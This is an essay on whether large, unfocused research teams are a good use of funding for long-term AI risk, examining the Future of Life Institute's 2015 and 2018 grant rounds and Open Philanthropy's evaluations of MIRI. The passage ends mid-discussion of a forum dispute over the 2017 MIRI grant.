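# Whether large, unfocused research teams are a good use of funding for long-term AI risk

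## The question and the arguments on each side

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that AI systems much more capable than those in use at the time of funding will cause very large or irreversible harm. Foundations, individual donors and, more recently, governments fund research on how to reduce it. Some proposals come from broad teams that name a large problem but no definite plan. Critics say that grants to such teams mostly buy promising researchers free time, meaning paid research time that they can use as they choose, with no agreed output. Defenders tend to agree but don't see this as a criticism, because they think an immature field needs free time more than anything else.

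Suppose a foundation has $3 million to spend. A university group asks for all of it to employ ten researchers for three years, at $100,000 per researcher per year, to "study the long-term safety of advanced AI". The proposal has a good account of why the problem matters and one sentence on priorities, which the team will set as the field develops. The foundation could instead fund ten separate applications, each for $300,000 to employ one researcher for three years on one question. One applicant wants to know whether a language model that refuses dangerous requests in English also refuses them in languages that are rare in its training data. Another wants to measure how often a monitoring program misses a fault that someone has deliberately hidden in computer code. Both options cost the same and employ ten researchers, who could even be the same people.

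### How a research grant works

A grant often starts with a call for proposals, in which a funder publicly invites applications and usually lists topics and criteria. Applicants describe the work and its cost, and reviewers rank the applications. The money goes to the winner's university or institute, which keeps a share for overheads and pays the salaries. The researchers then report back, typically once a year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that ran an early call of this kind for AI safety, followed this pattern closely. Under its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), where "RFP" means "request for proposals", applicants sent a short summary, a panel invited the better ones to write a full proposal, outside experts reviewed those in confidence, and another panel ranked them.

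The institute offered two kinds of grant. A project grant paid for research with stated methods, duration and outputs, and gave a small group of collaborators roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years. A centre grant gave roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million to set up or run a research group with a broad subject, which would choose its own projects and decide much of its work later. Applicants for a centre could ask for about three times as much money as applicants for a project, but they had only five more pages to describe the research (twenty instead of fifteen).

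General support is even less restrictive, since an organisation may spend the money on any part of its work. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute a grant of this type. Its staff wrote in *Future of Life Institute General Support* that the institute's past work had impressed them but that they had some reservations about its current plans. That combination would be surprising in the write-up of a project grant. A fellowship pays a named person, usually through a stipend for a fixed period, and may give that person almost complete freedom to choose the topic.

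The line between buying research and buying time is blurry, because both kinds of grant pay for researchers' time and differ in what the researcher has agreed to do with it. Most of the money in both halves of the invented example goes on salaries. Even the holders of the Future of Life Institute's project grants could spend them on "teaching buyout", which compensates a university for releasing an academic from lecturing.

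### Size, focus and specification

The phrase "large, unfocused team" covers three largely independent properties. Size is the number of people on the team. Focus is the degree to which members work on one question or on parts of one plan. Specification is how precisely a proposal describes the planned work and the criteria for success.

A team's size can change without changing its focus or the specification of its work. Thirty people might run the same safety test on thirty AI models, following one written protocol. Three people could follow the same protocol on the same models, but they would take much longer.

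A team of six researchers can lack focus even if each has an exact written protocol, with dates and outputs. If all the protocols concern how AI systems behave when they believe nobody is watching, the team is focused. If one concerns that and the others concern chip exports, legal liability, voting theory, image recognition and the history of nuclear treaties, it is not.

Specification can also vary while a team's size and focus stay the same. Four mathematicians might want to know how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. They could promise to test three named candidate methods in eighteen months, or they could say they will think about the problem until they understand it.

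In the invented pair, the ten separate projects are together about as scattered as the broad team would be. Each is focused only in the sense that one person is working on one thing. By choosing them, the foundation gets a stated topic for each project but gives up whatever ten people gain from working in the same place. Evidence on team size from science in general is useful for assessing that loss, but not very useful for assessing the value of stated topics. A lone fellow with a three-year stipend and no stated topic has as much free time as anyone on the broad team, so a critic who objects to free time should object to that fellowship too.

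### The case against broad teams

No single author seems to have made this case in full. Some have argued parts of it, and the rest is fairly easy to construct.

The case against broad teams begins with the difficulty of checking their progress. A funder who wants to know halfway through whether a grant is going well has to compare the work with what was promised. For the project on languages, the funder can check whether the researcher has run the test and in how many languages. The broad team promised to study long-term safety, and almost any paper on a related subject counts as doing that. To make proposals easier to assess, the Future of Life Institute encouraged applicants to state what they would produce and in which year. The British government's AI Security Institute normally pays grants from its Challenge Fund monthly in arrears, and only after reports on milestones.

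Without commitments like these, the funder has to judge the research directly, and not every funder can. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd explained his grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that supports speculative research on AI safety. He was glad to endorse speculative basic research but did not really know how to evaluate it, and he preferred to defer to experts, whom he thought PIBBSS had. That seems reasonable, but it means he has to judge the experts instead of the research, and a critic can ask how he would find out if he had picked the wrong ones.

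The next step in the argument is that the team's work drifts away from long-term AI risk. Academic careers reward work that other people in the same discipline want to read, and most of those people do not work on long-term AI risk. A member of the broad team can spend her second year extending her doctoral thesis without breaking any promise. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the team can end up as ten people pursuing ten earlier interests.

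A large, unfocused team also leaves no one accountable for the results. The director can show the foundation the two best papers, and if the other eight researchers produced nothing useful, none of them had promised a specific result. Someone who took $300,000 to test a model in forty languages and never tested it would have a harder time explaining that to the funder.

Finally, the money may pay for work that would have happened anyway. The counterfactual value of a grant is the value of what it causes:

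counterfactual value = value of what happens with the grant − value of what would have happened without it

If a foundation gives $3 million to a team of ten researchers, and six of them would have done much the same work on their existing salaries, the grant has added the work of only four people. That is $750,000 each, rather than the $300,000 the foundation thought it was paying. The true cost is probably lower, because the university can now spend the six salaries on something else. But the foundation does not choose how that money is spent, and it may go to work unrelated to AI.

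This last step has the best documentary support, but that support comes from a competition for project proposals that rewarded stated outputs. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) looks back on that competition, the 2015 call, to which the foundation had contributed. Its staff had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally address AI safety while the researchers carry on with what they would have done anyway. Such proposals relabel that research in the words of the funder's call. Specification evidently does not prevent relabelling, and a public list of topics might even encourage it, because every applicant can see which words to use. The worry about counterfactual value is therefore real, but it also applies to the ten separate projects, and it favours them only if there is some further reason to think that broad teams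 relabel more.

### The case for broad teams

Defenders of large, unfocused teams usually start from how little is known about which research will help. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which gives Open Philanthropy's reasons for contributing to the 2015 call, says the field was at too early a stage to be confident about which research directions would matter. If that is right, a funder who insists on a definite question is asking researchers to guess. It would be better to explore, which means trying an approach of unknown promise instead of a known one in order to learn whether it is better.

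However, the staff who wrote this were pleased by breadth *across* proposals, and ten separate projects on ten questions also provide that. Unlike a fixed project, a free team can change its question, and an invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose that ten researchers each start on a different question. Two of the questions will reward three years of work, the other eight will yield nothing, and one year is enough to see which are which. Under fixed projects, two people do useful work for three years, so the foundation gets 6 useful researcher-years out of 30. In a free team, two people do useful work in the first year, and then all ten work on the two good questions for two years, which makes 2 + 20 = 22. (This generously counts the fifth person on a question as being as useful as the first.) If only four of the other eight researchers move, the total is 2 + 12 = 14. If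 nobody moves, it is 6 again, the same as under fixed projects, but the foundation doesn't get the reports that fixed projects would produce.

The critic's drift and the defender's exploration are thus the same freedom, and the disagreement is over what researchers do with it. There is also a reply open to the critic here. The foundation could give ten grants for one year, look at the results, and put the remaining money into the two questions that survived. It would get the same 22 researcher-years and keep the decision for itself. This works if the funder can recognise a dead question about as early as the person working on it. I.e. the crux is who finds out first, and whether that person has a reason to act on it. (Economists have a formal model of exploration, and biomedical funding offers something close to a test of it.)

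Many defenders think researchers are the first to know whether their work is going well, and that asking them for proof does damage. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recommends unconditional grants to worthy individuals. He argues that people who must keep justifying their existence to funders spend effort making their work legible to outsiders, avoid ambitious projects and lose much of their real productivity. He would also pay people for what they have already done, so that a good record earns more freedom. Mowshowitz has three times been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme, so he has also seen the process from the funder's side. He discloses that he lives on unconditional support himself.

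Zvi's advice applies to individuals whom the donor knows and is confident would use the freedom to attempt something great. The broad team may not meet that condition. The university group in the example will hire most of its ten people after the money arrives, so the foundation has to rely on the director's judgment in choosing people, which is a weaker basis for trust than knowing them.

The remaining argument is that groups train people. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. Its *May 2021* (2021) grant report describes an award of up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing at David Krueger's new AI safety laboratory in Cambridge. The fund's managers cited Krueger's own work, but they also expected the laboratory to draw promising junior researchers into the field and to shift the thinking of senior ones. If this is the purpose of a grant,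 the funder should judge it by where the students went afterwards rather than by a list of papers. This seems a strong argument for putting people together, but a laboratory with one question and a strict timetable also trains students. It may train them less well if learning to choose a question is part of the training, though the fund's remarks do not settle that.

### Judging organisations by what they produced

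Donors can also judge a grant by its results rather than by a plan written in advance. For *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2016), a donor who writes under the name Larks read the year's papers from organisations working on AI risk and compared them with each organisation's budget.

Larks considers the alternative of funding good researchers wherever they work. At the extreme, a donor who admired the 2016 paper on logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) would pay Scott Garrabrant, one of its authors, rather than his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Larks prefers to judge organisations because doing so helps to keep them accountable. He adds that if only the skill of researchers matters, the choice of organisation makes little difference unless organisations hire substantially different people,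 in which case the donor has to judge organisations anyway.

The second argument does not address an organisation with one excellent researcher and nine mediocre ones, where a donor who supports the organisation pays for all ten. Judging by his remarks on recent hires, Larks might reply that donors should look at the organisation's total output, which would reflect the nine mediocre researchers. He doubts that donors should look mainly at the newest employees, because an organisation could hire productive newcomers and so conceal a decline in output or focus among the people already there.

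This partly answers the critic. An organisation that expects donors to read its papers every December has a reason to care whether its staff drift, even if no proposal specified their work. It is a weaker answer for the ten-person team in the example, which has no papers yet. Larks grants that his method favours mature organisations, and replies that many of the new ones already had enough money to build a record before asking for more, but whoever first funded them had to decide without one.

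Larks also makes a larger concession, that nobody can directly measure a change in the risk from AI. Health charities can count years of life and investors can count profit, but comparing safety organisations has no standard unit and involves "a lot of judgement". He focused on published papers over blog posts and conferences, and asked whether researchers with no interest in safety would probably have written each paper anyway. His approval of an organisation therefore reflects one careful reader's judgement of its papers. Milestones do not measure risk either. The report on the forty languages will show that somebody tested the model in them, but the foundation will still have to decide whether this made a catastrophe less likely.

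Since nobody can compare grants by the risk they remove, one has to compare them by things that people can find out. Four questions seem to be worth asking of every case:

- What did the applicants promise? A vague promise is easy to keep, so this has to come before any talk of success.
- What did the money buy, in people, papers, tools or anything else that still existed when it ran out?
- What would have happened without it? The answer is nearly always an estimate, and often the estimate of someone with a stake in it.
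- Could the funder tell? That is, if the grant had gone badly, would anything the funder saw have looked different?

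## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants: one research centre and many small projects

In its 2015 competition, the Future of Life Institute funded one broad research centre and dozens of smaller projects. It chose them in the same months and under largely the same rules, so comparing them does not require adjusting for different funders or years.

Most of the money came from Elon Musk, who announced a $10 million gift to the institute after its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the call opened on January 22, full proposals were due on May 17, and the grants started on September 1. The institute planned to spend about $6 million in this first round. Open Philanthropy's staff thought this would leave promising proposals unfunded, so the foundation added $1,186,000. In *And the winners are…* (2015), the institute's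 president, Max Tegmark, announced that 37 teams out of almost 300 applicants would share about $7 million over three years.

The Future of Life Institute accepted centre applications only on AI policy, including forecasting, while projects could cover almost anything that would make AI more robust or beneficial. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 32 project grants, four grants for conferences and education, and one centre grant. The centre grant went to the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It was worth $1.5 million, the maximum the institute had announced for a centre and about a fifth of all the money awarded. The other 36 winners shared roughly $5.5 million, an average of about $150,000 each.

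In the public summary of their proposal, Bostrom's team said that the centre would develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact, and would test ways of regulating advanced AI before anyone had built it, but they did not say which policies they would develop. Many project leaders were more specific. Heather Roff, whose project received $136,000 according to the news report *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, planned to work out what "meaningful human control" of weapons means and publish a free dataset of semi-autonomous weapons. Benjamin Rubinstein promised software for finding weaknesses in systems that learn from data.

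But a small grant could be vague too. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow, asked for money to pick out useful questions about the future of AI and answer some of them. She named two studies already under way and left the rest open. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310, which together with $8,700 from another funder would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Apart from its size, that looks a lot like a centre grant. (All these descriptions come from short public summaries. The full proposals were longer and may have been more exact.)

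### Three-year budgets and small requests

Musk's gift came with the condition that the institute spread it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants asked for the same amount in each year of their project, so funding short projects made it hard to spend the later years' money. If the panel funded a one-year project for $100,000, it would have $100,000 left over in each of the next two years, but it could not give that money to a three-year project because there would be no first-year money to go with it. GiveWell explained that the institute could hardly have spent its whole budget if it had funded any project shorter than three years.

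Open Philanthropy's contribution loosened this constraint. Its staff also suggested to some applicants that they stretch a one-year or two-year budget over a longer period, and many agreed. This was sensible, but it means that some plans lasted three years because of the donor's schedule rather than the needs of the research, so their stated duration was not a sign of careful planning.

The institute also had to issue its "multi-year" grants as a series of one-year grants, so researchers with a three-year plan could not be sure of funding for all three years. Some grantees told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan their work and to get their universities to approve new posts.

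The institute's advice on grant size probably mattered more. In an email that GiveWell reproduces, the institute told applicants that its final reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. It expected requests for $250,000 to succeed much more often than requests for $500,000, and requests for $100,000 to succeed more often still. It asked applicants to do whatever they could to lower their budgets. Open Philanthropy's staff summarized this as advice that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

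The staff thought this advice had a drawback, because it reduced what applicants could hope to get for the considerable work of writing a full proposal. Between the two rounds, some applicants from leading institutions withdrew proposals that the staff considered strong. Few of the winners worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, and the staff suspected that the withdrawals were part of the reason. The advice is a plausible explanation for the withdrawals, but the staff never asked the applicants who left why they did, and the several wavering applicants they spoke to all stayed in.

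By 2017 the foundation's staff were surprised that many of the three-year projects had an average budget of only about $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. A grant of that size can seldom pay for a new person. It is more likely to supplement the work of people whose salaries come from somewhere else, and who usually have their own research to do. If that is right, the push towards small requests made it more likely that the institute would pay for work already in progress.

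### Open Philanthropy's verdict in 2017

Open Philanthropy published its assessment in April 2017, a year and a half into the projects. The institute had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. These figures show that grantees were active, but the workshop total combines events they organised with events they only attended, and it is unclear how many of the papers would have appeared without the grants.

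The foundation's staff also sorted many of the grants into groups, mostly without naming them, because they did not want to damage anyone's reputation with a rough impression:

- Four projects seemed especially likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition.
- Six were on policy and strategy. The foundation would probably not have funded these directly, and it thought that at least some of them might well have happened anyway.
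- Eight went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These were "somewhat likely" to have pursued similar projects without the money.
- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to its summer programme. Open Philanthropy later funded both itself.

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants, so at least eight received no verdict. The clearly favourable verdicts cover 13 grants, just over a third. That might be a good result for research on a new subject, but it is hard to say without knowing how other competitions do on the same test.

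There are also reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who made the main judgements, had relatively low confidence in them because the foundation had not evaluated the projects in depth. He may have been fair, but he was far from an independent assessor, as he had helped to run the competition while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute's staff also reviewed the text before publication.

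The foundation tried separately to estimate the effect of its own $1,186,000. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Its staff read the first-year reports of those eight and thought six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. They were not sure these were the right eight, since without the extra money the institute might still have funded some of them by cutting the other projects' budgets.

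It sounds encouraging that six of the eight projects that nearly missed out went fairly well, but this would be more informative alongside the same figure for the other 29, which Open Philanthropy did not give. If three quarters of those had also gone fairly well, the reviewers' ranking would not have predicted progress, and the institute might have done as well by drawing lots among the good proposals.

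### Why a precise proposal does not prevent relabelling

The foundation's main lesson was to worry more about relabelling, which takes money away from finding and solving open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. Its staff did not say how many of the 37 projects they suspected of it.

The Future of Life Institute anticipated that researchers might repackage fairly mainstream programmes to fit its call. In *An International Request for Proposals*, a list of questions and answers for applicants, the institute called this "fishing for money" and said it would neither fund such proposals nor renew any it had funded by mistake. Applicants also had to explain how the proposal fitted their present research and list all their other current and pending funding. The institute added that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a bad candidate for a conventional funder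 such as the US National Science Foundation.

These rules cover the right things, but they rely on applicants' own answers, which the rest of the proposal cannot confirm. Suppose a laboratory working on image recognition already plans to measure how much accuracy a program loses when its pictures are blurred. A second laboratory has no such plan, but its director reads the call for proposals and proposes the same study. The two proposals could be identical, and both laboratories could then do the work, meet every milestone and publish three papers. The second laboratory's study happened only because of the grant, whereas the first would have done its study anyway, so its grant added only whatever the laboratory did with the money it saved.

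A more detailed plan would not have helped the funder tell relabelled work from new work, because a plan shows what researchers will do with a grant but not whether they would have done the same work without it.

Precision may even favour the relabeller. The first laboratory knows that its pictures are usable and already has half the code, so it can promise dates with confidence, while the second has to guess. The institute's reviewers scored feasibility and the team's qualifications for the topic, and the first laboratory would look better on both. The institute tried to correct for this by telling applicants that they did not need earlier publications on the subject and that it wanted people to enter new areas. But a reviewer comparing two similar proposals would still find it hard to choose the unproven team over the proven one.

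Not every grantee who continued earlier work was merely relabelling it, though. Andre Platzer, one of the 2015 winners, had built KeYmaera, a program for proving that computer-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft systems are safe. He openly proposed to extend it to machines that rely on AI. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy had him in mind. His earlier work was the best reason to fund him, but it also makes the grant's effect hard to judge, because only he could say whether he would have extended KeYmaera to AI without the grant.

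The foundation's worry also combines two faults that can occur separately: the work would have happened anyway, and it does little for safety. The eight grants to people in effective altruism may have had only the first. If a grant replaces money that such a group would have spent on its safety project, the group can spend the savings on more safety work, whereas the image laboratory would probably spend them on more image recognition. So a funder who cannot tell what a grant will cause has some reason to prefer people who share its aims, because less is lost if it guesses wrong. This argument favours trust in people over detailed plans, and it applies to centres as well as individuals.

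Each year, a committee read every grantee's report to check that the work was progressing and still matched the spirit of the proposal, and it could cut or end the grant. These reviews could catch researchers who drifted from their proposals, but not those who had proposed their existing work and then did it.

### What came out of the centre

The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) described the centre's team as computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts. Their output was also varied. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, a page on the Future of Life Institute's website that also covers events of 2018, lists three papers from April 2016. Bostrom wrote about whether AI developers should be open about their work, and Toby Ord drafted a paper on lessons from the development of the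 atomic bomb. Stuart Armstrong and others wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, on how people can safely interrupt a learning system. The centre also held two workshops, one on controlling AI and one on policies for responsible development.

Armstrong's paper is technical, although the call was for centres on AI policy. It drew by far the most press attention of the three, with hundreds of articles according to Kumar. A defender of broad teams could argue that a strict policy project would have excluded it. A critic could reply that the institute could fund technical work through its 32 project grants and did not need the centre for it.

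The unfinished work was even more scattered. It included a research agenda on dangerous information, a paper on decision theory, an early paper on arms races and a few weeks of work on technology forecasting that covered the future of blockchains. The item that turned out to matter most was a "Global Politics of AI Research Group", which Carrick Flynn was working to set up with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale.

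That item is the best evidence that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) descends from the Strategic Research Center. According to GovAI's own history, Dafoe founded it in 2018 within the Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent research organisation in 2021. The history lists two predecessors, the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale, from 2016, and the Governance of AI Program at Oxford, from 2017, but does not mention the Strategic Research Center. Kumar, however, calls the Oxford programme the main research programme to have "evolved from this center".

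The two accounts are consistent. Someone at the centre helped to set up the Yale group, and GovAI succeeded both that group and the Oxford programme. The centre grant therefore seems to have helped GovAI come into being, but there is much weaker support for saying that GovAI exists because of it. Dafoe was already at Yale and interested in the subject, and the claim that one programme evolved from the other comes from the website of the funder, which has an interest in making its grants look successful.

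Other funders paid for much of what followed. Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute about $2 million in general support, mainly for reserves and new staff. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* reports that GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $770,000 from two other funders by July 2022. The $1.5 million from 2015 came early, so it may have mattered more than its share of the funding suggests, but nobody can say how much more.

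Kumar lists a second descendant, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge was then setting up. The case for crediting the 2015 grant with this centre is weaker. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and another Cambridge group had developed the proposal, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The announcement came on December 3, 2015, only three months after the Future of Life Institute's grants began, so most of the work on the proposal had probably happened before the money arrived.

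### Comparing the centre with the projects

The centre fell short of its own promise. Bostrom's team had set out to develop policies for governments to enact. In 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher at the Governance of AI Program, told the Future of Life Institute that the team did not yet have policy recommendations that were robust and concrete enough for the near term. Much of its work was still about framing the questions. By the same standard, a project leader who promised a dataset but delivered a discussion of what it should contain would have failed.

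Yet Leung's answer may have been the right one. If three years of study had shown that nobody knew enough to recommend a policy, publishing recommendations just to satisfy the proposal would have been worse than publishing none. Defenders of vague promises can argue that this one left the researchers free to make no recommendations, but it would also have left them free to do no work.

Judged by its papers, the centre also looks expensive. It received about a fifth of the competition's money and had listed three papers by the autumn of 2016, one of them a draft. The whole competition had 43 by the following April. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the dates differ and the centre's list may be incomplete. More importantly, a count of papers leaves out GovAI, which still existed when the grant ended and has trained people who went on to work in governments and AI companies.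 GovAI is probably the most substantial result that anyone has traced to the 2015 competition.

It is also unclear whether the centre's work depended on the grant more than the projects' work did. The Future of Humanity Institute had existed since 2005, and Bostrom was already writing about these questions. Open Philanthropy thought two groups of grantees might have done similar work without the grants. The centre probably fell into one of them, because its grant was for policy and strategy work by people close to effective altruism. But Open Philanthropy thought nine of the promising projects would probably not have happened without the grants, and those nine are the strongest evidence in this case for project grants.

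The institute had more influence over the centre than over the projects at the start, because it expected to give significant feedback on centre proposals and little on project proposals. Afterwards, it could have had trouble telling a bad grant of either kind from a good one. It could see that the centre's promised policies did not exist, but it had no obvious way to tell whether this was because the subject was hard or because the team had used its freedom poorly. It could check whether a project had produced the promised output, but not whether the researcher would have produced it without the grant.

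This evidence can't settle which kind of grant is better. The panel chose the winners rather than assigning grants at random, and it funded only one centre. That centre had a famous director, an established host and about ten times the money of a typical project, and it worked on policy while most of the projects were in computer science. Any of these could explain a difference in results. Bostrom's group might still have helped to start GovAI if the panel had given it a project grant of $150,000.

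Comparisons made in hindsight also favour the centre, because one grant to one well-known organisation is easy to follow and nobody seems to have followed the other 36 as carefully. The project winners included Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano and Percy Liang, and tracing what their students and collaborators did next might reveal just as much impact.

### The 2018 round

In 2015 the institute said it would spend the rest of Musk's gift on the areas that proved most promising, but it gave a different reason for the subject of its second round. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) restricted the call to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform humans at all cognitive tasks, because most of the new money in the field was going to more immediate problems. This argument rests on neglect, not on whether the 2015 grants for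 long-term work had done better than the others.

This round had no category for centres. Project grants ran from about $50,000 to $400,000, and the institute published a list of specific problems collected from safety researchers. It kept the rule against repackaging. Applicants whose work was not directly about general intelligence could still explain why it was a necessary stepping stone. This was reasonable, but applicants who were repackaging their work would give the same explanation.

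The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) says that 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten received $2 million in total. About one team in 18 succeeded, compared with about one in eight in 2015. The average grant was $200,000, slightly more than the 2015 average excluding the research centre. In *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018), Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, says that the new round was more narrowly focused than the diverse first one. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of the new round's results like the one Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017.

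Most of the ten titles name a question or a method, such as Marcus Hutter's formal study of how to control a universal AI. The two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Hutter and to Allan Dafoe, whose project was called "Governance of AI Programme". That title is the name of Dafoe's research group, though he said his team had identified a set of questions to work on, so the plan may well have been definite. Although the institute had stopped inviting proposals for research centres, it was still funding the one that had grown out of its first round.

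## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: general support for work that outsiders could not judge

The centre that Bostrom led was both broad and loosely specified, so it is impossible to tell from its record which of the two mattered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is a better test of vague plans because its scope was narrow. In 2016 it was small, with a budget of about $2 million a year, and its one aim was to find out how people could build AI far more capable than themselves without a catastrophe. But nobody, at MIRI or elsewhere, could list in advance what the work would produce. Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI five grants totalling about $14.8 million, nearly all of it expressly as general support.

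### What the research was for

Theories of rational choice usually treat the decision-maker as separate from the problem. This suits a chess program, because no move on the board can alter its code. But a robot in a laboratory runs on a computer that is part of the room, the world is far too large for it to model in full, and some of its actions could change how it thinks. According to MIRI (2018), the central difficulty was that nobody could say exactly what good reasoning and good decisions are for an agent that is part of its environment.

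One part of this work concerned uncertainty about mathematical facts. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi could sensibly give a one in ten chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires certainty about everything that follows from what one already accepts, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. No real reasoner has time to work out all those consequences. Logical induction, MIRI's best-known result, offers a way around this problem. Another part of the work concerned systems that reason about computations like their own, as a program might have to do before handing control to an improved copy of itself.

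In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense (Soares, 2018). MIRI did not expect developers to install any of it in their products. Soares gave the example of infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, as the best mathematicians of 1700 were. Later mathematicians found better concepts and passed them on, so mathematics students today no longer have this confusion.

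Milestones are hard to write for this kind of work. A patron in 1700 who knew to ask for "a definition of the size of an infinite set by 1703" would already have had much of the answer. Soares thought that naming a problem precisely was half the work of solving it, and that MIRI could not yet name its own. Progress was also hard to recognise afterwards, because a result that removes a confusion tends to sound obvious once stated. Soares admitted that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

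MIRI had a substitute for milestones. Each year its research leaders predicted how much progress they would make in each area, from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and later graded the results themselves. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) shows that their predictions were often wrong. For 2016, they predicted a 3 for work on making AI systems tolerate errors but gave themselves a 1. They predicted a 1 for work on how an agent can trust a smarter successor but gave themselves a 4. When MIRI later merged these areas into one category, the misses largely cancelled out, and MIRI warned readers that this made its forecasts look more accurate than they were.

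That is honest record-keeping, but the same people led the research, made the predictions and gave the scores. A funder could not have judged whether a result deserved a 4 or a 2 without reading the mathematics.

### The 2016 evaluation

Open Philanthropy tried to read the mathematics. It asked MIRI for five notable papers or results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers so that each had two readers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

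Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The clear exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof software that reasons about itself, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The foundation thought the reviewed work as a whole was comparable to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

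They also doubted that the agenda mattered much. Most did not think solving its problems was crucial, and they strongly agreed that doing so was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Before the reviews began, MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, bad reviews were weak evidence about MIRI's progress. But an organisation that had made no progress would have good reason to make the same prediction. The foundation saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, so it used them and held its conclusion about relevance tentatively. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, which gave the staff some reason to think they were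 missing something.

They felt one could argue for any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year. The top figure, for two years, would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. They chose $500,000 because it would best signal their view that MIRI had substantial value but had not earned full funding.

Much of that value lay outside the research. MIRI had been writing about how to give an AI the right goals since at least 2001, when very few others were, and it had helped other researchers and organisations get started. Part of the 2016 grant compensated senior staff for the time they had spent on the evaluation. The grant as a whole was partly a reward for earlier work and partly a hedge in case the reviewers were wrong.

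The foundation expected to renew the grant after a year. After two years, though, it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from a newer agenda on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### Why the grant grew

In October 2017, well before the two years were up, the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the write-up of that grant, attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The unnamed reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning.

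The fifth item in the 2016 evaluation was logical induction, the result that did most to change the funder's mind a year later. None of the outside academics saw it, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the foundation to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and reviewed it themselves.

One enthusiastic review is weak support for a $3.75 million grant, and the foundation said it would not generally make such a grant to a laboratory on that basis alone. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical. But the review had strengthened a more modest claim, that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. The staff also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because they had by then made several other grants in the field.

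The modest claim covers too wide a range of odds. If success would be worth $1 billion, a 1 percent chance of it is worth $10 million, well above the grant, while a 0.01 percent chance is worth $100,000. A single review, even a very positive one, can hardly distinguish those two cases. It also matters how many people the foundation asked before it found this reviewer, which it did not publish.

### The dispute over experts and milestones

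The 2017 grant led to a long argument on an online forum for effective altruists. One critic, who had no objection to risky research, thought the foundation had explained far too little for so large a sum. The critic wanted an open call that stated the questions, a panel of experts to judge both the projects and the applicants, and money in phases. For example, a team of five might get €1.5 million for five years and then have to show it had been effective before getting more. The critic said that without such rules the grant looked like a "buddy system".

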